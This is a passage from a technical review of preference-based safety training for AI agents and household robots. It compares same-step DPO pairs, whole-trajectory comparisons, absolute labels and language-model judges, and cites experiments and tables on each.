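Let $h_t$ be everything the agent has seen and done before step $t$, and $y_t$ its action at that step. A plus sign marks the safe trajectory and a minus sign the unsafe one. DPO on whole trajectories tries to increase

$$\sum_t \log \pi(y_t^+ \mid h_t^+)\;-\;\sum_t \log \pi(y_t^- \mid h_t^-)$$

while DPO on two actions with the same history $h$ tries to increase

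$$\log \pi(y^+ \mid h)-\log \pi(y^- \mid h)$$

When training compares whole trajectories, the loss depends only on the total difference between their log-probabilities, measured relative to the reference model. Training could raise that difference by 2 by making the safe action about seven times as likely, relative to the unsafe one, at the decisive step. It could also leave that choice unchanged and make twenty unrelated actions in the safe trajectory about 10% more likely each. When the two actions being compared share the same history, training can raise the difference only by making the safe action more likely relative to the unsafe one.

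With enough pairs, many differences unrelated to safety, such as a subfolder's name, should cancel out. But this takes a lot of data, and it doesn't work for differences that tend to accompany safety. If the robot often did very little in the safe trajectories, training will also reward doing very little.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to put a peach from the fridge onto a dirty plate. To do this safely, it must wipe the plate first and close the fridge afterwards.

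| Training | What the robot did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of safe actions | Opened the fridge, wiped the plate, placed the peach, closed the fridge, then kept placing the peach | Took the precautions but never declared the task done |
| Whole-trajectory DPO | Opened the fridge, placed the peach on the dirty plate, declared the task done | Unsafe |
| Same-step pairs | Opened the fridge, wiped the plate, placed the peach, closed the fridge, declared the task done | Safe and complete |

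Placing the peach is correct only after the robot has wiped the plate, so the action appears in both safe and unsafe trajectories. A whole-trajectory pair rewards it in the safe one and penalises it in the unsafe one. A same-step pair would start just after the robot opened the fridge and would rank wiping the plate above placing the peach. Closing the fridge is a separate decision and would need its own pair.

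### Building a pair by rewinding

A robot almost never meets exactly the same situation twice, so somebody has to construct these pairs. Lee and colleagues' method, SafeBranch, does so from the robot's own mistakes. In one example, the robot has to clean a dusty electric fan with a wet paper towel:

1. **Detect the violation.** The robot proposes to wipe the fan while it is running. A program checks the proposal against a written safety condition, which requires the fan to be off.
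2. **Rewind.** The simulator returns to the moment before the action.
3. **Get advice.** A critic, here GPT-4o, looks at the scene and the history and recommends turning the fan off first. The robot's own model reads this advice and chooses a new action, which is to turn off the fan.
4. **Remove the advice.** The safe and the unsafe action now follow the same description of the situation, with no hint in it.
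5. **Filter.** A language-model judge keeps the pair if the robot had enough information to justify the safe action without the advice, could carry it out and still finish the task, and would avoid the violation by doing so. The researchers then review what is left.
6. **Train.** The model briefly imitates the safe actions, as a warm-up, and then learns from the pairs with DPO.

Some violations appear only at the end. In the same task, the robot later declares it has finished while the sink is still running. The critic then has to work out which step to return to. The program detected 853 violations, and 585 were of this kind. All the violations together yielded 753 pairs, of which 633 passed the filters and 475 came from training tasks.

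The decisive step isn't always clear. In 390 of 743 candidate pairs, the danger depended on something that happened earlier, and the new attempt avoided the danger in only 255 of those. Filtering can discard bad repairs, but it can't produce good ones for hazards that build up over several actions.

Removing the advice from the training prompts was essential. When Lee and colleagues left it in, the robot safely completed 13.8% of test tasks, compared with 28.1% when they removed it. On the fan task, the model trained with advice went back to wiping the running fan when it no longer received advice.

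### Results on household tasks

The main test uses *IS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of 161 simulated household tasks. Of the 110 tasks with safety risks, Lee and colleagues used 78 for training and 32 for testing. They also made two sets of variants, one with an extra object in the room (147 tasks) and one in which the robot has to handle a different object (138 tasks). "Safe success" is the share of tasks the robot completed without a violation. All versions used the same model, Qwen3-VL-32B, and training sets matched in size.

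| Training | Task success | Safe success | Safe success, extra object | Safe success, different object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.048 |
| Imitation of safe actions | 0.594 | 0.219 | 0.347 | 0.434 |
| Whole-trajectory DPO | 0.656 | 0.000 | 0.118 | 0.075 |
| Whole-trajectory DPO, both trajectories successful | 0.594 | 0.000 | 0.097 | 0.063 |
| Same-step pairs without warm-up | 0.656 | 0.250 | – | – |
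| Same-step pairs with warm-up | 0.594 | 0.281 | 0.355 | 0.469 |

These figures correspond to one safe success on the 32 test tasks before training, seven after imitation, none after whole-trajectory DPO and nine after training on same-step pairs. Whole-trajectory DPO did no better when both trajectories in each pair completed the task, so the failure wasn't only due to confusing safety with success. The gap between none and nine is hard to attribute to chance, even with only one training run per method.

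The gap between imitation and same-step pairs is much less certain, because it is only two tasks and Lee and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint on the same 32 tasks they reported. With an extra object in the room, the two methods differed by about one task in 147. Same-step pairs had a clearer lead in the share of individual safety conditions the robot met, at 0.589 against 0.390 with an extra object and 0.795 against 0.689 with a different object.

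The imitation method also copied the safe actions that rewinding and advice had produced. Much of the improvement may therefore come from finding the decisive step and a safe action there, and less from contrasting that action with the unsafe one. But training on the contrast alone, using same-step pairs without the warm-up, still produced eight safe successes, one fewer than the full method.

That ablation also suggests that the warm-up may have caused the loss of usefulness. Overall task success fell from 0.656 to 0.594 with the full method, or from 21 tasks to 19. It fell by the same amount after imitation alone and not at all without the warm-up. A drop of two tasks is weak evidence, but success also fell on the variants, from 0.899 to 0.819 with an extra object and from 0.803 to 0.694 with a different one. *IS-Bench* reports a similar trade-off for untrained models, which acted more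 safely but completed fewer tasks when they reasoned about safety.

The variants are altered versions of existing tasks. Each source task produced at most two variants with an extra object, so the 147 variants came from at least 74 source tasks, many of which were probably in the training set. The results show that the robot stays cautious when a room changes, but they are weaker evidence of how it would handle hazards it has never encountered. Even the best version failed to complete most of the test tasks safely. It left 13 unfinished and completed 10 unsafely, nearly always by leaving a hazard behind at the end.

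### What the method needs

SafeBranch trains on comparisons but still relies on ground-truth safety information, in the form of 321 hand-written safety conditions across the 161 tasks. Each pair begins when a program finds that an action or a final state breaks one of these conditions. This finding is an absolute label, so no judge has to decide which of two outcomes is safer. A hazard that no condition covers never produces a pair.

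The environment must also be rewindable. A developer can restore a copy of a shared folder, but can't make colleagues forget the salaries they have read. For real robots, Lee and colleagues suggest that a person could stop a dangerous action before it happens and supply a safe one. They also suggest that developers should collect examples of irreversible accidents only in simulation. They haven't tested either idea on a physical robot.

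They did try a version without rewinding on SafetyALFRED, a second household benchmark, using recorded tasks. They told the model what category of hazard it faced and kept its new action only if it matched the benchmark's correct answer. After training, the model chose the correct action at 43.8% of hazardous steps, up from 27.4%. This version replaced rewinding with known answers, so it needed even more ground truth. The procedure produced no pairs for food spoilage, and accuracy there didn't change.

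*GPO* (2025), a method for reasoning problems, finds the decisive step without a written condition for each hazard. It completes a solution many times from different steps, estimates how much each step improves the expected result, and returns to the step with the largest gain to try alternatives. A safety version would need many extra runs and a way to tell whether each run ended safely.

Developers could also keep the critic and skip the training. When GPT-4o supervised the untrained robot as it worked, with access to the same safety conditions, safe success was 0.406, compared with 0.281 for the trained robot, and it was also higher on both sets of variants. However, a trained robot no longer needs the critic. Building the pairs took 1,875 calls to GPT-4o, and a critic that checks every step would use that many in about 235 tasks. A developer with only a few high-stakes tasks might reasonably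 prefer the critic.

### Why whole trajectories failed here but not elsewhere

Agarwal and colleagues also compared whole trajectories, and their tool-using agents mostly became safer or more useful. Their experiment differs from Lee and colleagues' in several ways. Agarwal and colleagues' model kept generating new rollouts during training, while Lee and colleagues' whole-trajectory DPO learned from a fixed set of pairs. Agarwal and colleagues' agents could also refuse tasks, which many of the tests called for, and they worked with software tools rather than objects in a kitchen. Because the experiments differed in all these ways at once, we can only guess which difference explains the opposite results.

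Fixed pairs may be part of the reason the robot learned nothing, since they can't correct mistakes that the model starts making later in training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed pairs with fresh answers on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On a test of following instructions, the model's win rate rose from 27.3% to 53.2% with DPO on fixed pairs, and to 83.1% with DPO on fresh answers. GRPO reached 75.2%. The pattern was the same in mathematics, with smaller gaps. But even fixed pairs brought a large improvement in these tests, so they can't be the only reason.

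Fixed pairs of whole trajectories can also work for agents. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text-based household tasks, online shopping and database queries. Its average score was 60.93 after imitation, 63.47 after DPO on whole trajectories, and a nearly identical 63.82 after DPO on pairs that shared a history and then diverged. Gao and colleagues point out that comparisons at single steps are statistically noisy, because a developer has to judge each step by running the task several times from there, and a handful of runs gives only a rough estimate. Their best version, which scored 67.28, combined both kinds of pair with comparisons of short groups of actions, such as walking to the fridge, opening it and taking out an apple.

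Pairs of single steps worked better than pairs of whole trajectories in an experiment with research agents that use web search and files. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, started from an agent's failed attempts and had a stronger model propose other actions at each step. The agent then continued from the most promising ones, and the researchers kept a pair only if the agent reached the correct answer. On the GAIA benchmark, training on these pairs raised accuracy from 35.9% to 49.5%, while training on whole-trajectory pairs raised it to 38.9%. When the researchers repeated the training on new failures, the whole-trajectory version fell below its starting accuracy on the easiest questions by the third round. They say the agent unlearned things it could already do because whole-trajectory training penalizes every step of a failed attempt,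 including the good ones.

Checking that a step was decisive seems to matter more than the amount of data. Without the check, the method had six times as many pairs but reached only 43.6%. Like SafeBranch, however, it needs ground truth, in this case the correct answer to each question. Its agents work with software, so whole-trajectory pairs do badly outside physical tasks too.

Comparing whole trajectories can also work on physical tasks. In *GRAPE*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ranked a robot arm's whole trajectories, trained on the best and worst, and sampled new ones for the next round. When they ranked the trajectories for safety, collisions fell by 37%. In 300 trials on a real robot, their general version succeeded 50.3% of the time, compared with 39.3% for DPO with a preference at every step. The new trajectories may have helped. Whole-trajectory comparison may also suit collisions,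 which depend on the course of a whole movement, better than the peach task, where the danger comes from one missing wipe.

Refusals could explain the rest of the difference. On a harmful task, the choice to refuse often determines whether the whole trajectory is safe, so comparing whole trajectories is close to comparing that one action. The household robot has a harmless task and must add one precaution partway through. It also rarely did so before training, so there may have been few distinct safe trajectories to learn from. Both explanations fit the results, but neither has direct evidence. Training the household robot on whole-trajectory comparisons of fresh rollouts would show how much of the difference came from using fixed pairs.

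### People comparing paths from the same view

SafeBranch gets its safety information from a program, whereas *CHOP* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026) gets it from people, without rewinding anything. The researchers started with recordings of robots that human operators had steered around people and obstacles. For each camera image, they drew four possible paths: the one the robot took, two copies of it rotated left and right, and one based on an annotator's view of which side would be better. Annotators saw two paths at a time on the same image and chose the safer or more appropriate one.

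Eight annotators compared paths on 187,920 images, with six pairs per image, for a total of 1,127,520 comparisons. Two people judged each image independently and agreed 79.3% of the time. Because both paths in a pair start from the same place and the same view, a preference can't be due to anything the robot did earlier. But the researchers compared paths wherever they had an image, including places where nearly any path would do, rather than looking for decisive moments.

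The researchers used the comparisons in two ways. The simpler was to train a navigation model to imitate the path that won the most comparisons for each image. The other was to fit a Bradley–Terry reward model, which predicted 83% of people's choices on unseen recordings, and train the navigation model to score well on it without straying far from its original behaviour. The baseline model imitated the path the robot had actually taken. The table shows how often each model's planned path came within one robot's width of an obstacle.

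| Navigation model | Recorded path | Preferred path | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 5,529 | 2,219 | 2,156 |
| ViNT | 5,192 | 3,848 | 3,497 |
| OmniVLA | 2,453 | 897 | 845 |

Near-collisions fell by half on average when the models imitated the preferred path, and only slightly further with the learned reward. As with SafeBranch, most of the benefit came from having a better action to copy. The difference was larger on a real four-legged robot, which had to get past pedestrians, pillars and desks. It reached its goal in 20% of trials with the baseline, 49% with the preferred paths and 56% with the learned reward. Collisions fell by 46% and emergency interventions by 80%. The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain because each method had 45 trials, five for each combination of model and setting. For ViNT, copying the preferred path led to slightly more collisions than the baseline,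 while the learned reward eliminated them.

These experiments show that people's comparisons can improve on the recorded behaviour, but nobody compared whole journeys in them. CHOP also avoids rewinding only because nobody has to carry out the alternative paths. Annotators can imagine where a path a few metres long will lead, but they would find it much harder to foresee from one image that a robot will leave the sink running ten steps later.

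Seneviratne and colleagues also let annotators call both paths bad, and left those answers out of the training data. A Bradley–Terry model can't use them, but they mark the places where the robot had no acceptable path and perhaps should have stopped.

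## Does a comparison teach more than a label?

In theory, a score should provide more information than a comparison. If a judge rates the danger of two trajectories at 3 and 7 out of 10, anyone can tell which one the judge considers safer, but nobody can work out the scores from the ranking. Information theory has a general rule for this, the data-processing inequality: no calculation on data can add information about what the data measure. A developer who collected scores would then not need to collect comparisons separately.

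Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) point out in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that people don't compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. A ranking calculated from scores can therefore contain different errors from one that people give directly, whereas this argument assumes the errors are the same. A judge who grows stricter during the day might rate the severity of a serious leak as 5 in the morning and a minor one as 6 in the afternoon, which puts them in the wrong order. If she saw the two leaks side by side, she would be equally strict with both and would probably order them correctly.

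### Crowd experiments

The researchers tested this with seven tasks, each with 100 workers, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. About half the tasks asked factual questions, such as the distance between two American cities, and the others asked for opinions, such as how good an advertising tagline was. The researchers randomly assigned each worker either to answer each question with a number or to choose which of two questions had the larger answer. They then turned the numbers into rankings by comparing each worker's consecutive answers, and counted a tie as half an error.

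The table's figures come from Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so their "error" is how often workers disagreed with each other.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
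| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of a tagline | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of a search result | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors in six of the seven tasks. The advantage was large for circles and piano notes but only 2 to 4 points in the other four. The 2014 paper gave the error for scored distances as 46% instead of 20%, which made comparing look far better on that task than it does here.

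Comparing was also faster, but the table gives the time for a whole task. Workers who compared saw the questions in pairs and may have given fewer answers, so the difference in time per answer could be smaller than the table shows.

### When comparing wins

Comparisons contain fewer errors than labels, but each carries less information because it has only two possible results. To find out which effect matters more, Shah and colleagues used a model close to Bradley–Terry in which every item has a hidden quality. A person who scores an item reports its quality plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. A person who compares two items perceives the difference in quality plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports only which item seems better.

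Suppose people make $n$ judgments, spread evenly over $d$ items. With the best method of estimation, the average squared error per item in the worst case is

$$\text{scoring: } \sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{comparing: between } b_\ell\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n} \text{ and } b_u\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

The multipliers $b_\ell$ and $b_u$ depend on $\sigma$ and on how widely the qualities range, but not on $n$ or $d$. Comparing is therefore certain to have the lower error if $b_u\sigma^2 < \sigma_c^2$, and scoring is certain to have the lower error if $b_\ell\sigma^2 > \sigma_c^2$. With 100 trajectories, 1,000 scores and a $\sigma_c$ of 1, the error of scoring is 0.1. Collecting 2,000 judgments would halve the error of either method, so more data doesn't change which method is better. That depends on how noisy a single comparison is relative to a single score.

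The theorem leaves a wide range of cases undecided. With the constants in the 2014 paper, $b_u$ is never below 80, so comparing is certain to do better only if scoring errors are about nine times as large as comparing errors. Most real tasks probably fall in the undecided range, where only an experiment can show which method is better.

Shah and colleagues ran one by combining the answers of five workers at a time in three of the tasks:

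| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Rank correlation, comparing | Rank correlation, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Rank correlation measures how well the estimates reproduce the true order, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. Comparing pairs recovered the order better in all three tasks. It also estimated the values better in two of them, and the two methods were practically equal on the third, spelling. But the researchers first stretched or shrank the estimates to fit a known range. Comparisons alone could not have provided that scale, so rank correlation is the fairer test.

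### Do people agree more when they compare?

None of those tasks involved safety. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the largest set of human safety judgments with agreement rates for both labels and comparisons. More than 70 crowdworkers read a chatbot's answers to provocative questions. They labelled each answer safe or unsafe by checking it against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers to the same question from least to most harmful. They agreed with one another on 81.7% of the labels but on only 60.9% of the judgments of which answer was less harmful.

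Chance agreement doesn't explain the difference. About 55% of the answers were unsafe, so two people who labelled at random in that proportion would agree about 51% of the time. Two people who picked at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time. Agreement was therefore 31 points above chance for labels and 11 points above chance for preferences.

The workers even had help with the rankings, because they could see the labels and had to rank every harmless answer above every harmful one. That rule decided the order of any pair with one harmless and one harmful answer. Their disagreements must have come almost entirely from pairs in which both answers had the same label, where they had to decide which of two harmful answers was worse or which of two harmless answers was more harmless.

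A comparison can add to a label mainly by distinguishing between outcomes that share it, but people disagreed most about these distinctions. This is a problem for the view that comparisons alone are enough. A wrong verdict may not matter much when both answers are harmless, since neither needs correcting, but when both are harmful it rewards the more dangerous one.

Comparisons also seem to work better when the judge has only one thing to compare. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed on 66.5% of safety judgments when they judged safety separately from helpfulness, but on only 61.7% of judgments when they gave a single overall preference.

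A label with more grades could capture some of the differences that a two-way label misses, but it is harder to apply. Ji and colleagues trained a filter on the severity grades in PKU-SafeRLHF. It classified 94% of unsafe conversations as unsafe, but gave the right grade to only 47% of those in the lowest severity grade and 64% of those in the highest. Some of these errors may come from the filter itself, but the annotators had also found it difficult to sort harms consistently.

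### The same experts comparing and rating

Agreement rates on labels and preferences are hard to compare directly, because deciding whether an answer is unsafe and choosing between two unsafe answers are different tasks. A fairer test would have the same people judge the same items both ways and convert the results to the same form. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with Chinese paintings in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*.

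Fifteen experts judged 150 paintings in three categories, with five experts and 50 paintings in each. They first rated every painting from 1 to 5 on composition, colour and three other qualities. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs from their category, with ties allowed. The researchers then calculated which painting in each pair had the higher rating, to check both methods on the same pairs.

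| Measure of agreement | Comparing | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the five experts' full rankings (0 to 1) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Agreement on single pairs, corrected for chance | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Pairs on which all five experts agreed | 42.4% | 28.7% |

Comparing did better than rating on all three measures. One reason is that the experts used the rating scale differently, even though they had all seen reference paintings for each level. Their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of ratings that were either 1 or 5 was only 10% for one expert and 81% for another.

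These results agree with Shah and colleagues' experiments but seem to conflict with BeaverTails, most likely because the absolute labels were so different. People can often agree on whether an answer breaks a list of rules, and with only two labels to choose from, they have little else to disagree about. On a five-point scale without such clear rules, their ratings depend much more on personal standards. Comparisons may therefore be a better substitute for a fine scale than for a simple safety label.

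The experts also spent far longer on comparisons, about 108 hours against 7 for ratings. A single expert's comparisons, which took about 7 hours, gave a ranking that correlated at 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts' ratings took less than an hour and a half in total and correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. Zhao and colleagues matched the pairs and the number of experts, but not the time spent. With equal time, ratings from more people might have worked just as well.

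### Irrelevant changes and language-model judges

Most newer training methods use language models as judges. These models don't get tired or rush to finish a paid task, but they have other weaknesses, some of which are worse when they compare two outcomes than when they label one.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) measured how easily irrelevant features sway a judge model. They recorded which of two chatbot answers the judge preferred. Then they had another model rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style, without changing its facts or correcting its mistakes, and asked the judge again.

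The rewritten answer won about 35% of the time when the judge compared the two answers directly, but it overtook the other answer only about 9% of the time when the judge scored each one separately from 1 to 7. All three styles had similar effects. The four judges were Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones were hardly more resistant than the smaller ones.

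A coarse scale can make a judge look more stable than it is. For example, a judge that gave every answer a 5 would never change its scores, but it would be useless. Tripathi and colleagues addressed this with tasks that had three formatting rules a program could check. Some answers followed every rule and others broke one or more. At first, judges usually identified the better answer, whether they compared two answers directly or scored each one separately. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, direct comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two rules. Separate scores stayed about as accurate as before.

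They also gave the judges pairs in which both answers followed all the rules and differed only in style, so the correct verdict was a tie. The judges could declare a tie but did so in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. When they scored the answers instead, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases.

In safety training, a judge that rarely declares a tie could reward style instead of safety. If two agents both leak a payroll file, but one ends with a confident message about how carefully it checked the permissions, a judge comparing their trajectories may favour that agent even though the harm is the same. MOSAIC's judge reads the agent's plans and safety checks as well as its actions, which gives it even more text that could sway its judgement.

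Comparisons can also contradict each other, as they did in the group of four rollouts that Agarwal and colleagues printed. Tripathi and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 10.8% of samples. A 70-billion-parameter Llama judge did so in 7.6%. Separate scores can't produce such contradictions, because numbers always have an order.

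### Asking the same question again

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair. The rate was above 20% for 28% of the pairs and reached 56% for one.

Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality. When the same judges scored the answers separately, both judges' scores averaged above 9 out of 10, and the average gap within a pair was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. In direct comparisons, the judges still tended to pick a winner. Training can produce similarly close pairs, because rollouts come from a single model and often resemble one another.

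If each of MOSAIC's six verdicts on a group of rollouts had an independent 13.6% chance of differing from the judge's usual verdict, all six would match the usual verdicts 42% of the time. The actual figure could be higher, since MOSAIC uses a larger judge and many safety differences are more obvious. A developer could repeat each comparison and take the majority verdict. In Yagubyan's data, a single comparison matched the majority of 50 about 87% of the time, and it took a majority vote of 11 comparisons to reach 95%.

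Some of the instability came from the order of the answers, which Yagubyan shuffled between repeats. Agarwal and colleagues also found an order bias in their judge. With the models set to give their most predictable output, the rate of differing verdicts fell to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. But a judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. The two models disagreed about the usual winner in 7 of the 29 pairs, and rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the usual winner in 5 of 20 tests.

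Separate scores were noisy too. About 45% of the variation in them came from the judge giving different scores to the same answer, and a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points. So if the judge reads two answers once each and gives them an 8 and a 9, the developer can't tell which is better. Scoring still has one advantage over a single forced choice, because a developer who sees two close scores knows there may be no real difference between the answers.

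These judges are much weaker than the best current models, and they judged chatbot answers rather than the safety of an agent's actions. The closest evidence for agents is Agarwal and colleagues' own test, in which training with comparisons led to fewer successful attacks than training with a two-way label. Comparisons can evidently be useful even when the judge is unreliable, and one reason may be how GRPO uses the labels.

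### Groups with no signal

GRPO gets no signal from a group in which a pointwise judge gives every rollout the same label. If each rollout has a probability $p$ of being safe, this happens to a group of $G$ rollouts with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

| Chance that a rollout is safe | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 1% | under 1% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% |

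The problem gets worse as the agent gets safer. When 90% of its rollouts are safe, about two thirds of all groups of four are wasted, and at 99%, only about one group in 25 contains an unsafe rollout that training can correct.

Real tasks produce even more groups with no signal than the average suggests, because some tasks are much easier than others. If an agent always behaves safely on half of its tasks and never on the other half, its average is 50%. That average would predict that 13% of groups of four give no signal, but here no group gives one. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that differences between tasks can only raise the share of groups with no signal. It also reports results from training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics, with answers marked right or wrong. In one run with groups of four, 69% of the 800 groups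 recorded gave no signal. Every answer was wrong in 55% of the groups and right in 14.5%.

Comparisons can produce a signal in all of these groups. If all four agents leak the payroll file, but one leaks it to three people and the others to the whole company, a comparison can reward the smaller leak, while a two-way label can't. This is the best argument for using comparisons in training, particularly at the start, when an agent may have no safe rollouts to learn from.

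The case for comparison is much weaker when every rollout in a group is safe. Labels give no signal for such a group, but that isn't always a loss, because there may be nothing left to correct. A judge that rarely declares ties will still rank the rollouts, and GRPO will turn that ranking into advantages as large as those for a real difference in safety. As an agent improves and more of its groups are entirely safe, a growing share of what it learns from comparisons could be the judge's preferences about style.

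Nie and colleagues also showed that labels can provide a training signal without comparisons. They gave every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. If all four answers are wrong, training makes all four less likely. They proved that, on average, the updates from such groups raise the chance that at least one of the next four answers will be right.

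| Method | Accuracy with groups of 4 | Accuracy with groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage relative to the group average | 28.4% | 81.7% |
| Fixed advantage of +1 or −1 | 73.8% | 85.8% |

The model's accuracy before training was 25.5%, so with groups of four it learned almost nothing from the usual advantage. Either a fixed advantage or a larger group solved most of the problem. A version that replayed stored pairs of correct and incorrect solutions reached only 50.8% with groups of four. A program can check answers in mathematics, whereas a safety judge can make mistakes, which a fixed advantage would repeat at full strength. Still, the results show that a weak signal from two-way labels is partly due to how GRPO uses them, so a weak signal doesn't prove that the labels contain too little information.

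### The price in judge calls

Comparing every pair among $n$ rollouts takes $n(n-1)/2$ judgments, whereas labelling them takes $n$. The difference is small for MOSAIC's groups of four, which need 6 comparisons or 4 labels, but 8 rollouts need 28 comparisons or 8 labels. Judging each pair in both orders to cancel the order bias doubles the number of comparisons. Making each of the 6 comparisons in a group of four 11 times would take 66 calls.

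A developer could instead spend the same judging effort on labelling more rollouts. Six comparisons among four rollouts require the judge to read 12 trajectories, counting repeats. If the judge labelled 12 different rollouts instead, and 90% of rollouts were safe, the chance of a group with no signal would fall from 66% to 28%. But the agent would have to produce three times as many rollouts, which can take more resources than the judging if each one involves dozens of steps with real tools. Comparisons make more sense when rollouts take a lot of resources to produce and few to judge.

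Comparing fewer pairs also saves money, but the choice of pairs matters. Shah and colleagues proved that, for a given number of comparisons, comparing every item with one central item is about as efficient as spreading the comparisons over all possible pairs. Comparing each item only with its neighbours in a chain is much less efficient. In a group of 16 rollouts, comparing one central rollout with each of the others would take 15 comparisons, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

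In training, however, using fewer judgments in this way can bring back the problem that comparisons were meant to solve. If the judge compares each rollout once with the same outside reference and can't declare a tie, the result is again a two-way label, win or lose. If all four rollouts beat the reference, they get the same reward and the group gives no training signal. The Beam developers' judge also used a single reference but had five possible verdicts, which makes identical rewards less likely. Sorting the outcomes first is another way to use fewer judgments, and it can also reduce the number of absolute labels needed to find the safety threshold.

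Before choosing either format, a developer can test both on a few cases with known answers, as Shah and colleagues advised in 2014. For the folder task, a program could record who gained access to the payroll file in a hundred trajectories. The judge would then label each trajectory and compare a sample of pairs, including some in which both agents leaked the file and some in which neither did. If the judge's comparisons were accurate only when one trajectory was safe and the other unsafe, labels would provide the same information with fewer calls to the judge.

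## Can comparisons locate the line between safe and unsafe?

Even a perfect ranking of trajectories for the folder task wouldn't show how many of them are acceptable. More comparisons won't help, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the differences between trajectories' scores, so fitting it can't determine which score separates safe from unsafe.

### The constant that comparisons can't reveal

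If somebody adds the same number $c$ to the score of every outcome of a task, the chance that a judge picks A over B stays the same:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left((s_A+c)-(s_B+c)\right)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

The table gives two possible sets of costs for three trajectories. As in Safe RLHF, a cost above zero means unsafe.

| Trajectory | Costs, version 1 | Costs, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the payroll file to the whole company | 4 | −1 |
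| Opens it to the team | 3 | −2 |
| Reads it but shares only the project documents | 1 | −4 |

Every trajectory is unsafe in version 1 and none is in version 2, yet both versions predict that a judge will call the company-wide leak more harmful than the team leak 73% of the time, and the team leak more harmful than the reading 88% of the time. Even a million comparisons would fit both equally well. Most people would call the leaks unsafe, but they would be using what they know about salaries, which is absolute information.

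The constant can also differ from one task to the next, as Rafailov and colleagues proved for rankings of any length. Under the model, the chance that an outcome comes first is $e^{\text{score}}$ divided by the sum of $e^{\text{score}}$ over all the outcomes in the ranking. Adding a constant $f(x)$ to every score for task $x$ multiplies the top and bottom of that fraction by $e^{f(x)}$, which cancels, so the chance stays the same. A score of 3 on the folder task and a score of 1 on a payment task therefore don't show that the folder outcome is more dangerous.

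A trained cost model returns a number for every outcome of every task, but the judge's comparisons don't determine the constant included in each task's scores. That constant comes from the network's starting parameters and from how it generalises. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends testing such models on new pairs, on calibration and on the behaviour they produce, and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute value. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) adds that safety gating, which blocks outputs that look too dangerous, needs an extra calibration layer to turn scores into probabilities. Fitting that layer requires outcomes with known labels, and a single layer works for all tasks only if their constants are similar.

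Developers could ask judges to compare outcomes of different tasks. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory allows this, and argues that such comparisons can be more accurate because outcomes of different tasks tend to be further apart. These comparisons would fix the tasks' constants relative to each other, but one constant for the whole scale would remain unknown. Judges would also have to decide, for example, whether a salary leak is worse than a payment to the wrong account, which is harder than comparing two leaks.

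Comparisons can still make a system safer. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that if two reward functions differ only by a constant for each task, the same model is best for both under the usual penalised training. GRPO subtracts the group average, so the constants cancel there too. They matter when a developer wants to keep harm below a set limit, block an output or promise that a system is safe.

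### How few labels are enough

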